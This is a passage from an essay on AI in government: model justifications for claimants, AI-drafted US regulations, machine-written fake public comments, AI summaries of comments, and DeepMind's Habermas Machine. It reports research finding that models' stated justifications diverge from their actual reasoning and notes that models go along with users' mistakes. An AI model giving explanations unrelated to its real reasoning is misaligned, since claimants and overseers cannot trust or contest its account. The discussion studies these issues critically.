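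The comparison between a model's reasoning and its justification matters more for public bodies, since a claimant would get the justification. In all eight models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning stood up better than the justification. The gaps were small, at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, which may have helped. The two texts also used different types of argument in at least one in five dilemmas, and in two in five for Llama. Models appealed to consequences about twice as often in their justifications as in their reasoning. Some of these differences may be noise, because a single AI judge picked one main argument from texts that often contain several. Still, a claimant who rebuts the argument in the letter she receives may be rebutting one that the model hardly used in its reasoning.

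GPT-5.4 gave the best defences of any model, failing only 1 percent of the time. It was also the only model whose reasoning the researchers could not read, because OpenAI encrypts it, so they could not tell whether its justifications were related to its reasoning.

Henselmans and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring penalises a model for conceding points. Conceding a point can be the right response when the questioner is someone the decision affects, as Habermas would insist. If an official hears a claimant out and admits that her point weakens the case for refusal, reason-giving is working as it should. The test involved no affected people or real decisions, and it would be worth repeating with both.

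### People rationalise too

This counts against machines only if officials do better, and people in a famous experiment did just what the language models do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everybody denied that position had mattered when the researchers suggested it. The trial judge's statement that COMPAS made no difference to Loomis's sentence could be wrong in the same way, even if he was sincere.

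Lazar replied that institutions can explain their procedures and evidence without reading anyone's mind. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives a different reply in *Giving Reasons* (1995), and it works even if the stated reason had nothing to do with the decision. He points out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a city official refuses to let a café put tables outside because they would leave less than two metres of pavement for wheelchairs. Her reason covers every café with the same problem, so when the next one applies, she must refuse it too or explain what makes it different. Even if she really refused the first café because its owner was rude to her, she is committed to the reason she gave, and the owner can hold her to it when the official's friend applies for tables at another café.

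Schauer thinks the commitment is real but not absolute, because an official can depart from an earlier reason if she has a good enough argument. This is also why institutions sometimes prefer to give no reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and so don't bind later juries. (A reason for a general rule commits its author in a similar way, though there the public can answer before the rule takes effect.)

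Operative reasons still matter despite this reply. An official who dislikes immigrants can usually find a respectable reason to refuse each of them, and the reasons she has given will constrain her only if they start to conflict. But she has to remember what she wrote, and her colleagues might notice the pattern. A language model can produce a new and plausible reason for each of 100,000 claimants at almost no cost. If the letters all give slightly different reasons, they commit the agency to hardly anything.

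### When a machine's reason can bind an institution

The agency has to make the commitment because a model can't. The model has no record of last week's letter unless someone supplies it, and nobody can embarrass it by pointing out an inconsistency. But the law does not always treat the commitment as the agency's.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's false account of the refund rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court did not hold the tax office to a letter it had sent. The letter appeared to waive the interest on a taxpayer's debt if he paid a lump sum, and he paid it. An official had typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter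 whose wording went further than he intended. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making that decision. On that view, an agency that automates its letters more fully is less bound by them.

A machine's reason can work as Schauer describes only if the agency adopts it, either because an official with the power to decide signs it or because a statute treats automated letters as the agency's own. The reason must also be general enough to cover other people. An agency that writes "we do not count informal loans from relatives as income" commits itself to treating later claimants the same way, which it does not do by writing "your claim presents an elevated risk profile." Later claimants or their lawyers must be able to search the agency's reasons, with names removed. And if the agency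 contradicts an earlier reason without explaining why, a tribunal must be able to set the decision aside. Robodebt would have failed this last condition, since the department treated each defeat as if it concerned only one debt.

An agency that met these conditions could use its model to check its own consistency better than it could check its staff's. An official can't go back and decide the same claim afresh with one fact changed, but testers can rerun a model on it as often as they like. Suppose 1,000 letters give undeclared rent as the only reason for refusing a benefit. The testers remove the rent from each file and run the claims again. If 300 of the claims are still refused every time, the letters for those claims left out something that was enough for a refusal on its own.

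## Regulations drafted by AI and public comments read by AI

Before making a general rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish its reasons and let anyone respond, a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. By contrast, a claimant reads the reasons in a refusal letter only after she has lost, though those reasons can bind the agency in later cases. Unelected officials use notice-and-comment rulemaking to make binding law on matters like aircraft maintenance and food safety. Language models can now draft the proposal, write the public's comments, sort them for the agency and draft its replies, so a rule could go through the whole procedure without anybody thinking about it.

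### What each step contributes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default steps for making US federal regulations, as Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, describes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). The agency publishes a proposal explaining what it intends to do, so it gives reasons while the decision can still change. Anyone may then comment, and the agency must answer every significant point. The agency issues the final rule with a detailed justification, and the officials who adopt the rule have to answer for it. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to set it aside, which judges will do if the rule exceeds the agency's powers or if the agency's reasoning is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

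Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, and an agency may adopt the rule even if nearly every commenter dislikes it. But the agency may not ignore a good objection, even from one person. In the 1970s, the Food and Drug Administration required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned that this would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell. The agency didn't answer them or disclose the science it had relied on, and in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor.

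Scheuerman complained that Habermas never specified how public opinion would reach administrators. Notice and comment is one way, and it obliges administrators to reply. In practice it favours people who can afford lawyers. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that businesses sent more than half of the comments and had more influence than other commenters. Agencies also sometimes skip the procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) describes an executive order in which the president declared that loosening water limits on showerheads needed no comment period.

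### A draft in twenty minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's language model. DOT's rules cover the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines, among other things. According to notes of a meeting, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." He told colleagues that a rule should go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and that Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce the draft.

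More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that most of what goes into the preambles of DOT's regulatory documents is "word salad". He typed in a topic suggested by someone in the audience, and Gemini produced what resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, though it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. An agency uses the preamble to give its reasons, so if DOT's leaders think of preambles as word salad, they had stopped taking reason-giving seriously before they began using Gemini.

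Some staff were alarmed, saying that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. One thought staff jobs would shrink to proofreading. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, which left fewer people to catch errors.

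It is unclear how much of the plan DOT has carried out. One staffer told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published. Officials have since talked more about comments than about drafting. CDO Magazine reported that in July, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said DOT was using AI to speed up rulemaking and needed to digest tens of thousands of comments on its complicated rules. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that DOT uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal. In late August, DOT issued a policy on its staff's internal use of AI (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

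DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, proposed the most extreme plan in 2025, which was to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allotted 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds to review each comment, or 20 seconds for 2,000 comments. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes these plans, describes a tool called SweetREX that could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion.

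### Whether the reasons are the agency's own

US judges may not strike down a rule merely because they would have chosen a different one, so they look closely at the agency's reasons. A leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its stock during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert it into stock in the new company, citing principles that it believed courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that courts had not established those principles, and it would not uphold the order on a ground that the Commission had not given. The Commission then reached the same result on the basis of its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

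The Court distinguished between two orders that an instrumentalist would treat as equivalent, because an agency has to disclose its own grounds when it acts, and its lawyers can't supply better ones later. *Chenery* doesn't stop an agency from having AI write a preamble. Agency heads have always signed text that junior staff wrote, and the reasons become the agency's when the head adopts them. But if a judge finds a flaw in those reasons, the agency can't ask Gemini to fix it during the lawsuit. This restriction matters more now that a new justification takes almost no effort to write.

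*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a DOT rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The department dropped the rule because manufacturers mostly planned to install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held that dropping the rule was arbitrary because the department had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice.

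Ascher and Lewis expect rules written by AI to be vulnerable under *State Farm*, because models invent facts, misread long records and go along with a user's mistakes. Those are good reasons to distrust a hasty draft. A better model makes fewer such errors, but its drafts can still mislead judges, who assume when they read a careful discussion of airbags that somebody at the agency thought about them. That assumption was fairly safe when a person had to write the discussion. Now Gemini can write two competent pages rejecting airbags for an agency that never considered them. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking" (quoted in Ascher, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026).

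In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census was contrived. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but internal records showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court accepted that officials may have political motives they don't mention, as long as the reason they give is genuine.

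An agency lawyer may write up the case for a decision her superiors have already made, but if she can't find a decent argument, she will probably tell them. Ascher notes that a model is likely to produce weak but passable arguments when a user asks for them. An agency that replaces the lawyer with a model therefore loses someone who might have objected. The agency also can't treat the model's account of its own reasoning as a record of why the agency acted, since these accounts often leave out what produced the answer.

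Courts rarely discover that an agency's reasons are contrived, because agencies usually keep their deliberations private. AI could make this easier, since a prompt records exactly what an official asked for. Ascher gives an example in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026). In 2025, two DOGE staffers gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

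The government later argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context. In May 2026 a federal court rejected this defence, finding that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The court relied on free speech and equal protection, not on the Administrative Procedure Act, but prompts like these would also be strong evidence under that Act that an agency's stated reason was contrived. The ruling contrasts with the Australian one that let the tax office disown its automated letter.

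Prompts can serve as evidence only if someone outside the agency sees them. In a formal comment on a proposed rule about federal employment, Governing for Impact asked the agency whether it had used AI, what prompts it had entered, what the AI had produced and how staff had checked the output. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher bases the request on agencies' existing duty to explain the assumptions and methods of computer models they rely on. The comparison fits better when AI selects a safety standard or decides which comments matter, because the rule then depends on the AI and the public needs to know how it works, than when AI only tidies prose that readers can judge for themselves. Ascher concedes that the duty may not cover every use.

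Disclosure also does little good if officials barely read what they sign. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* quotes Ankur Saini, a DOT technology official, as saying that if humans stay in the loop on AI truck inspections, "your human will always be your limiting factor". Ascher wants rulemaking to have that limit, with agencies using no more machine-written text than their staff can properly evaluate, and no AI at all where checking the output takes as much work as doing the task. For example, a lawyer can check whether a draft rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check an AI-generated statement that it is consistent with all of them.

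### Comments that nobody wrote

People were flooding agencies with fake comments before language models could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had spent US$4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments. The marketing firms involved were supposed to recruit real supporters, with offers such as gift cards, but mostly fabricated people's consent. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication. A 19-year-old student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

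Many of the comments repeated the same few texts, so they were easy to group together. Language models can avoid this repetition, as Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). He used GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, to write 1,001 different comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid health programme. He submitted them through a federal website, where they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

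Anil Chaudhry, DOT's senior adviser for AI, would use a similar comparison to decide when an agency can scale up a model's work. He said it can do so once reviewers can't distinguish that work from a person's, as MeriTalk's *DOT's Chaudhry Says Trust Is Key to Scaling AI Across Government* reports, though he was speaking of government work generally. Weiss's fakes would have passed this test, because it measures whether text looks right rather than whether anyone should rely on it.

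In June 2025 the board of the Los Angeles region's air-quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that a consultant had used an AI-powered advocacy platform to send the agency more than 20,000 opposing comments. When staff contacted a few of the named senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the comments. Their replies don't establish how many comments were fake or whether the comments changed any board member's vote.

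The number of comments an agency gets matters even though comments aren't votes, because officials have limited time to read them. An agency could in theory disregard the number, and the FCC said that it had not relied on comments without substance. But if officials have 500 hours for reading, they can spend 15 minutes on each of 2,000 comments and only nine seconds on each of 200,000. A company that generates 198,000 comments uses up nearly all the time officials could have spent on the others. Everyone still has the right to comment, but equal participation also requires a comparable chance of influencing the decision, and whoever can buy the most text has a better chance.

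The damage also depends on what a comment contributes. An argument that a rule exceeds the agency's powers is just as good if a chatbot wrote it. But if a van driver writes that her safety sensor failed in the snow, it matters whether the driver exists. Officials who see enough invented accounts will start to doubt real drivers, who may have only their experience to offer. Agencies could ask commenters to prove who they are, though this would deter people who are afraid of their employers.

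### How ten comments disappear

An agency with too many comments to read can use AI to read them. The British government has built a tool for this called Consult, part of a set of tools named Humphrey. A language model goes through the responses in batches and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. The model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials see how many responses fall under each. Consult does not attempt the harder task of writing a statement that the whole group could endorse.

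The Scottish Government tried Consult in 2025 on a consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with more than 2,000 responses. The British government announced that the results were nearly identical to those of officials, and that such tools could save 75,000 days of analysis a year. The published evaluation gave an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

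F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool would score about 0.76 if 80 percent of its labels were correct and it applied 72 percent of the labels it should have. This is a respectable score, because people also disagree about which theme a comment belongs to. But it mostly reflects performance on common themes, which supply most of the labels.

Research gives some reason to worry that AI summaries of public comments will miss rare views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and evaluated summaries by 18 language models. They scored the summaries with a model they had trained on ratings from 4,500 people, and found that the summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues found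 that GPT-4 covered less than 40 percent of the information that differed between news articles about the same event. Newer models may do better, and human summaries aren't a perfect standard either. Yusen Zhang and colleagues found in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) that human summaries also represented different groups unfairly.

An accurate summary can still hide the one thing officials need to know. Suppose DOT proposes that every delivery vehicle carry a US$3,000 sensor, under a statute that covers only vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Most delivery vans weigh less. The department gets 2,000 comments, and a tool sorts them by their main theme.

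| Main theme | Comments |
|---|---|
| Too expensive for small firms | 840 |
| Would prevent accidents | 560 |
| Sensors are unreliable | 340 |
| Deadline is too short | 180 |
| Other | 80 |

Ten of the commenters have noticed that the statute doesn't cover light vans. Six of them complain mainly about the price and mention the statute only in passing, so the tool puts their comments under "Too expensive". It puts the other four under "Other". Officials read the table, offer small firms a discount and publish the rule. A court then strikes it down for vans. If the tool had misplaced all ten of these comments but sorted the other 1,990 correctly, it would still have been 99.5 percent accurate.

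Staff could check the tool by reading 100 randomly chosen comments, but this sample would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none of the ten. They would need to read about 520 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Ascher suggests comparing the summary with comments that the agency independently considers significant. This would help if a law firm had sent one of the ten, since staff would probably look for it, but not if they all came from ten van drivers.

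It would work better to have the model check each comment for any claim that the agency lacks the power to act or has a fact wrong. If it caught 90 percent of such claims and wrongly flagged 5 percent of other comments, it would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 100 false alarms, and a lawyer could read them all in a day or two. If only one commenter had spotted the problem, the model would have a 10 percent chance of missing it, so a large rule might justify running several models. Consult's developers have worked on a similar step that picks out responses containing detailed evidence.

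Ascher and Lewis point out that a US federal appeals court has said decision-makers who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail in their duty to consider comments. The court was talking about human staff, and judges haven't settled how far the principle reaches. The summary in the van example also isn't exactly skewed, because it reports what most people cared about. It describes public opinion well, but the agency has used it to judge whether the agency itself made mistakes.

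### What officials would otherwise not read

When thousands of comments arrive, agencies divide them among staff or hire contractors, who skim them, and a comment read late on a Friday afternoon may get very little attention. The person who decides usually sees only a summary. AI should be compared with this process rather than with an official who reads every comment carefully. A model can at least go through all the comments with the same instructions. In the van example, a competent search would give the ten unknown drivers a better chance than they have now of having a DOT lawyer read their comments, because staff would no longer have to guess from the letterhead which comments deserve close reading.

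AI can also help people write. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin found in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023) that, among complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, those probably written with a language model were more likely to win some relief from the company. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that by late 2024 models had helped write about 18 percent of the text in such complaints, with slightly higher use in areas where fewer people had degrees. These studies covered complaints rather than comments on regulations, but the same kind of help could reduce the advantage of businesses that can pay lawyers to comment.

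A person also has to find out that a proposal affects her. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that text that computers can search by meaning would help people find the parts of a rule that concern them. A van driver is unlikely to read 300 pages on vehicle safety, but she could ask a chatbot whether any of it applies to her 6,000-pound van.

These benefits depend on how an agency uses the time it saves. DOT could spend it on the 109 comments that a lawyer ought to read, or publish more rules and give each one less attention. Zerzan's remark about flooding the zone suggests the second. If other agencies do the same, the public will have more proposals to answer in the same amount of time, and only organisations with AI systems and staff to run them will keep up.

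### How to tell whether a comment mattered

The clearest evidence that officials considered a comment is a change to the rule that they would not have made without it. In April 2026 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) finalised a rule about its own rulemaking procedures. It had received 18 comments and made several changes in response, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Anyone can check which of the 18 comments asked for those changes, but they would also need DOT's drafts from before the comments arrived to find out whether it already planned to make them.

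Nobody can check by hand how an AI tool has read 20,000 comments, but an agency can test the tool. Ascher proposes running AI on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. But that comparison wouldn't reveal anything that both the tool and the agency had missed. A better test would use rules that courts blocked because the agency had neglected a comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court halted a plan to cut air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. Four dissenting justices thought that the comments had barely raised the point, so the case would be a suitably hard test. Because the case may be in a recent model's training data, testers should also add newly written objections to old sets of comments.

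DOT could also remove the ten comments about light vans and run the tool again several times. If the summary and draft replies stayed the same, those comments had no influence on what the tool gave officials. This would not prove that the agency ignored them, because an official might still have read them herself.

Most public comments won't change the rule, and they don't have to. Lafont thinks the losing side still deserves a justification. If drivers argue that a statute doesn't cover light vans, an official can justify the rule to them by considering their argument and explaining why the statute does. But if a model sorted the comments and wrote that explanation, and nobody at the Department of Transportation read either, the response was simulated, even if it is entirely correct. The drivers couldn't tell by reading it, but a congressional committee might be able to by asking the official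 who signed the rule to explain the answer in her own words.

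## The Habermas Machine and deliberation mediated by AI

Officials can use a tool like Consult to find out what people said about a proposal, but it won't help those people agree with one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system for that harder task. People write down their opinions on a political question, and language models turn them into a statement that the whole group might endorse. The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose discourse principle ties a norm's validity to whether everyone affected could agree to it. Some of Habermas's readers doubt that the people using it are deliberating.

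### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compare the system to a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes something that all of them could accept. In their experiments, small groups, usually of five people in the United Kingdom, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

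1. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. Most people gave reasons as well as a position.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
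5. The participants read a small set of statements produced in this way and ranked them. The same voting rule chose the group's initial statement.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of that statement.
7. The system used the critiques to write revised statements. The participants ranked these too, and finally chose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Both models started as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, and the researchers trained them further on ratings and rankings from earlier participants. When they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to win people's endorsement, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

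### An election inside a discussion

Suppose that a city with a weekday road charge asks five residents whether drivers should also pay at weekends. The first model drafts four statements (in practice it might draft 32):

- **A:** Extend the charge to weekends.
- **B:** Keep weekends free.
- **C:** Extend the charge, but exempt people who work at weekends.
- **D:** We want clean air and a charge that is fair to everyone.

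The second model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 and 4 | B | D | C | A |
| 5 | C | D | A | B |

D beats A by 3 to 2, B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so it wins even though nobody ranks it first. The Schulze method is a voting rule that always picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting their supporters' votes, which is useful when a model can word the same statement in many ways.

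This step aggregates preferences, as the committee's votes on buses, roads and refunds did. Nobody can control the result through the order of the votes, as the committee's chairwoman did, but it does depend on which candidates the model writes. If the model had not written D, C would have beaten both A and B by 3 to 2, and the residents would have had a real proposal instead of a platitude. A single wrong prediction can also change the result. If the second model wrongly predicted that resident 5 had the same ranking as residents 3 and 4, B would win.

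The voting rule also treats people's rankings as fixed, whereas deliberative theorists expect reasons to change them. Suppose resident 5 is a hospital cleaner who wrote that no bus reaches the hospital early enough for her Sunday shift. If residents 1 and 2 had read this, they might have moved C to the top of their rankings. C would then have beaten B and D by 3 to 2 and A by 5 to 0.

But people using the Habermas Machine don't read what the others wrote. The cleaner's argument reaches her neighbours only if a model includes it in a statement. The system does more than count preferences, because she can object in her critique that the initial statement ignored the buses, and the revised one may then mention them. However, if her neighbours change their minds, they do so from reading the machine's text rather than from hearing her.

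### What the experiments found

Altogether, 5,734 people took part in the experiments. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length.

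A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', and better at capturing the majority's perspective. According to the paper's summary, the machine's statements were also rated higher for perceived fairness. But the judges' ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

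A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who wrote only one statement per question, with no critiques to help them improve it. The result therefore doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator, who would talk to people and try again. It does show that software can write such a statement at least as well as a briefly trained person, in seconds rather than several minutes. Tessler and colleagues also consider speed and scale more important than any superhuman skill at mediation.

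The critiques seem to have made a difference. In three further sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They might have liked it better only because they had put more work into it. To rule this out, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank two kinds of statement, one from a version of the system that was given the critiques and one from a version that wasn't. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

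Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the share of members on the minority side of an issue from the share on the majority side, so a group that split 4 to 1 scored 80 − 20 = 60 points and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose after discussions through the machine, but not when participants exchanged their opinions directly.

A higher score isn't necessarily an improvement. A group that goes from 4 against 1 to 5 against 0 gains 40 points because its only dissenter gave in. Support for the majority's position did increase after the discussions, even though the initial statements gave minority opinions about as much weight as their numbers warranted and the revised statements gave them more. The dissenters may have had a fair hearing and changed their minds, or a fluent paragraph about what "we" believe may have made it uncomfortable to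 disagree. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. That counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people often don't know what influenced them, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings showed.

Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group, representative of the population, that discusses a public question. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited a demographically representative sample of UK residents, and the assembly replicated the main findings. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on some controversial issues, and the researchers found no sign that biased statements had caused this. Unlike Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, the Habermas Machine does not include a stage where participants hear from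 experts.

No public decision depended on any of these statements, so the experiments can't show whether people would write honestly if exaggerating might benefit them, or whether the losers would accept a policy based on the result. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but this doesn't show they could explain an opponent's reasons. A deliberative theorist would care more about that ability than about how many people endorsed the statement.

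### Fishkin's trilemma

The American political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve political equality, mass participation and deliberation at once. An election gives millions of people one vote each, but doesn't require them to think about the issues together. Anyone can argue in an online forum, but organised groups and people with free time dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a format Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens studies an issue, discusses it in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. This treats the participants equally and makes them think, but leaves out almost everyone else.

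Time is a large part of the problem. If 1,000 people each spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 50 hours. Tessler and colleagues give the example of American patients, doctors and other experts who deliberated over how to allocate donated kidneys. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation could ease the trilemma because people can write at the same time and a model can read everything they write.

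The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of about five people at most, and the researchers acknowledge that a statement meant to please 1,000 people might have very little content. It would also be hard to check whether such a statement contained opinions that nobody had expressed. They suggest working in stages. The 1,000 people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

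This is easier to check than one large summary, but it can distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, a view could prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000. A minority view could also disappear at the first stage. If 100 people who shared an objection sat one to a table, they would be outnumbered nine to one at every table, but if they filled ten tables, they would write ten statements. Whoever assigns the seats would therefore have some of the power that the committee's chairwoman had.

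The authors also set conditions for fairness at each step inside the machine. The candidate statements should reflect the range of opinion in the group, though the 2024 system had no mechanism to ensure this. The second model should predict everyone's rankings equally well, which is difficult because language models may understand people less well if they write in non-standard English. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the system's training sample. Designers have to choose the voting rule openly, since a different rule could give minorities more weight.

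Opacity is harder to fix. Because language models don't follow fixed rules, they can handle almost anything people write, but nobody can see exactly how they produced a statement. The authors accept that this can undermine the legitimacy of the result, and propose showing participants the rankings that the system predicted for them so that they can correct mistakes. The cleaner could then see that the system had predicted her ranking wrongly, but not why the first model left her bus out of the statement.

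*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a way to check the drafting as well. The system would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and would test each link by rewriting the clause without that contribution. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and a statement would need their approval to stand. It would also have to include a line naming the unresolved conflicts. Nobody has tested this design yet.

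### Whether agreement is the right goal

The critics doubt that even a fair and transparent Habermas Machine would produce deliberation. A writer for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, found the experiments statistically sound but thought they relied on too simple a view of deliberation. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about the kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, roughly people's freedom to work out through their own discussion what they can accept.

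In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that the Habermas Machine's designers have misread Habermas. In his theory, people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. But discussion can succeed without ending in agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in 2022 and held that every outcome must stay open to challenge. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, always produces a statement, even when a group's members have irreconcilable positions.

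Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a shared account of where people disagree, such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote. The first model could write such a statement, but the system would select it only if people were likely to rank it highly, and in the example it would have to compete with a vague sentence about clean air. The objection therefore applies to what DeepMind trained the system to select, and training it to select something else might answer the objection.

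Palomo Hernández also calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian, because their system picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. A 2022 predecessor did this, but the later version combines rankings and doesn't add up how strongly people feel. His more basic complaint applies to both versions, since both take people's existing preferences and look for the text that best satisfies them.

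### Talking to a machine

Each participant acts alone throughout, writing twice and ranking statements twice before making a final choice between two of them. Palomo Hernández concludes that the participant is a "political patient" rather than a political agent. Habermas's rules of discourse allow anyone to question any assertion, but participants here cannot address each other. Resident 3 might want to ask the cleaner whether she could share a car with a colleague, and the cleaner might have a good answer, but the process gives them no way to have that exchange.

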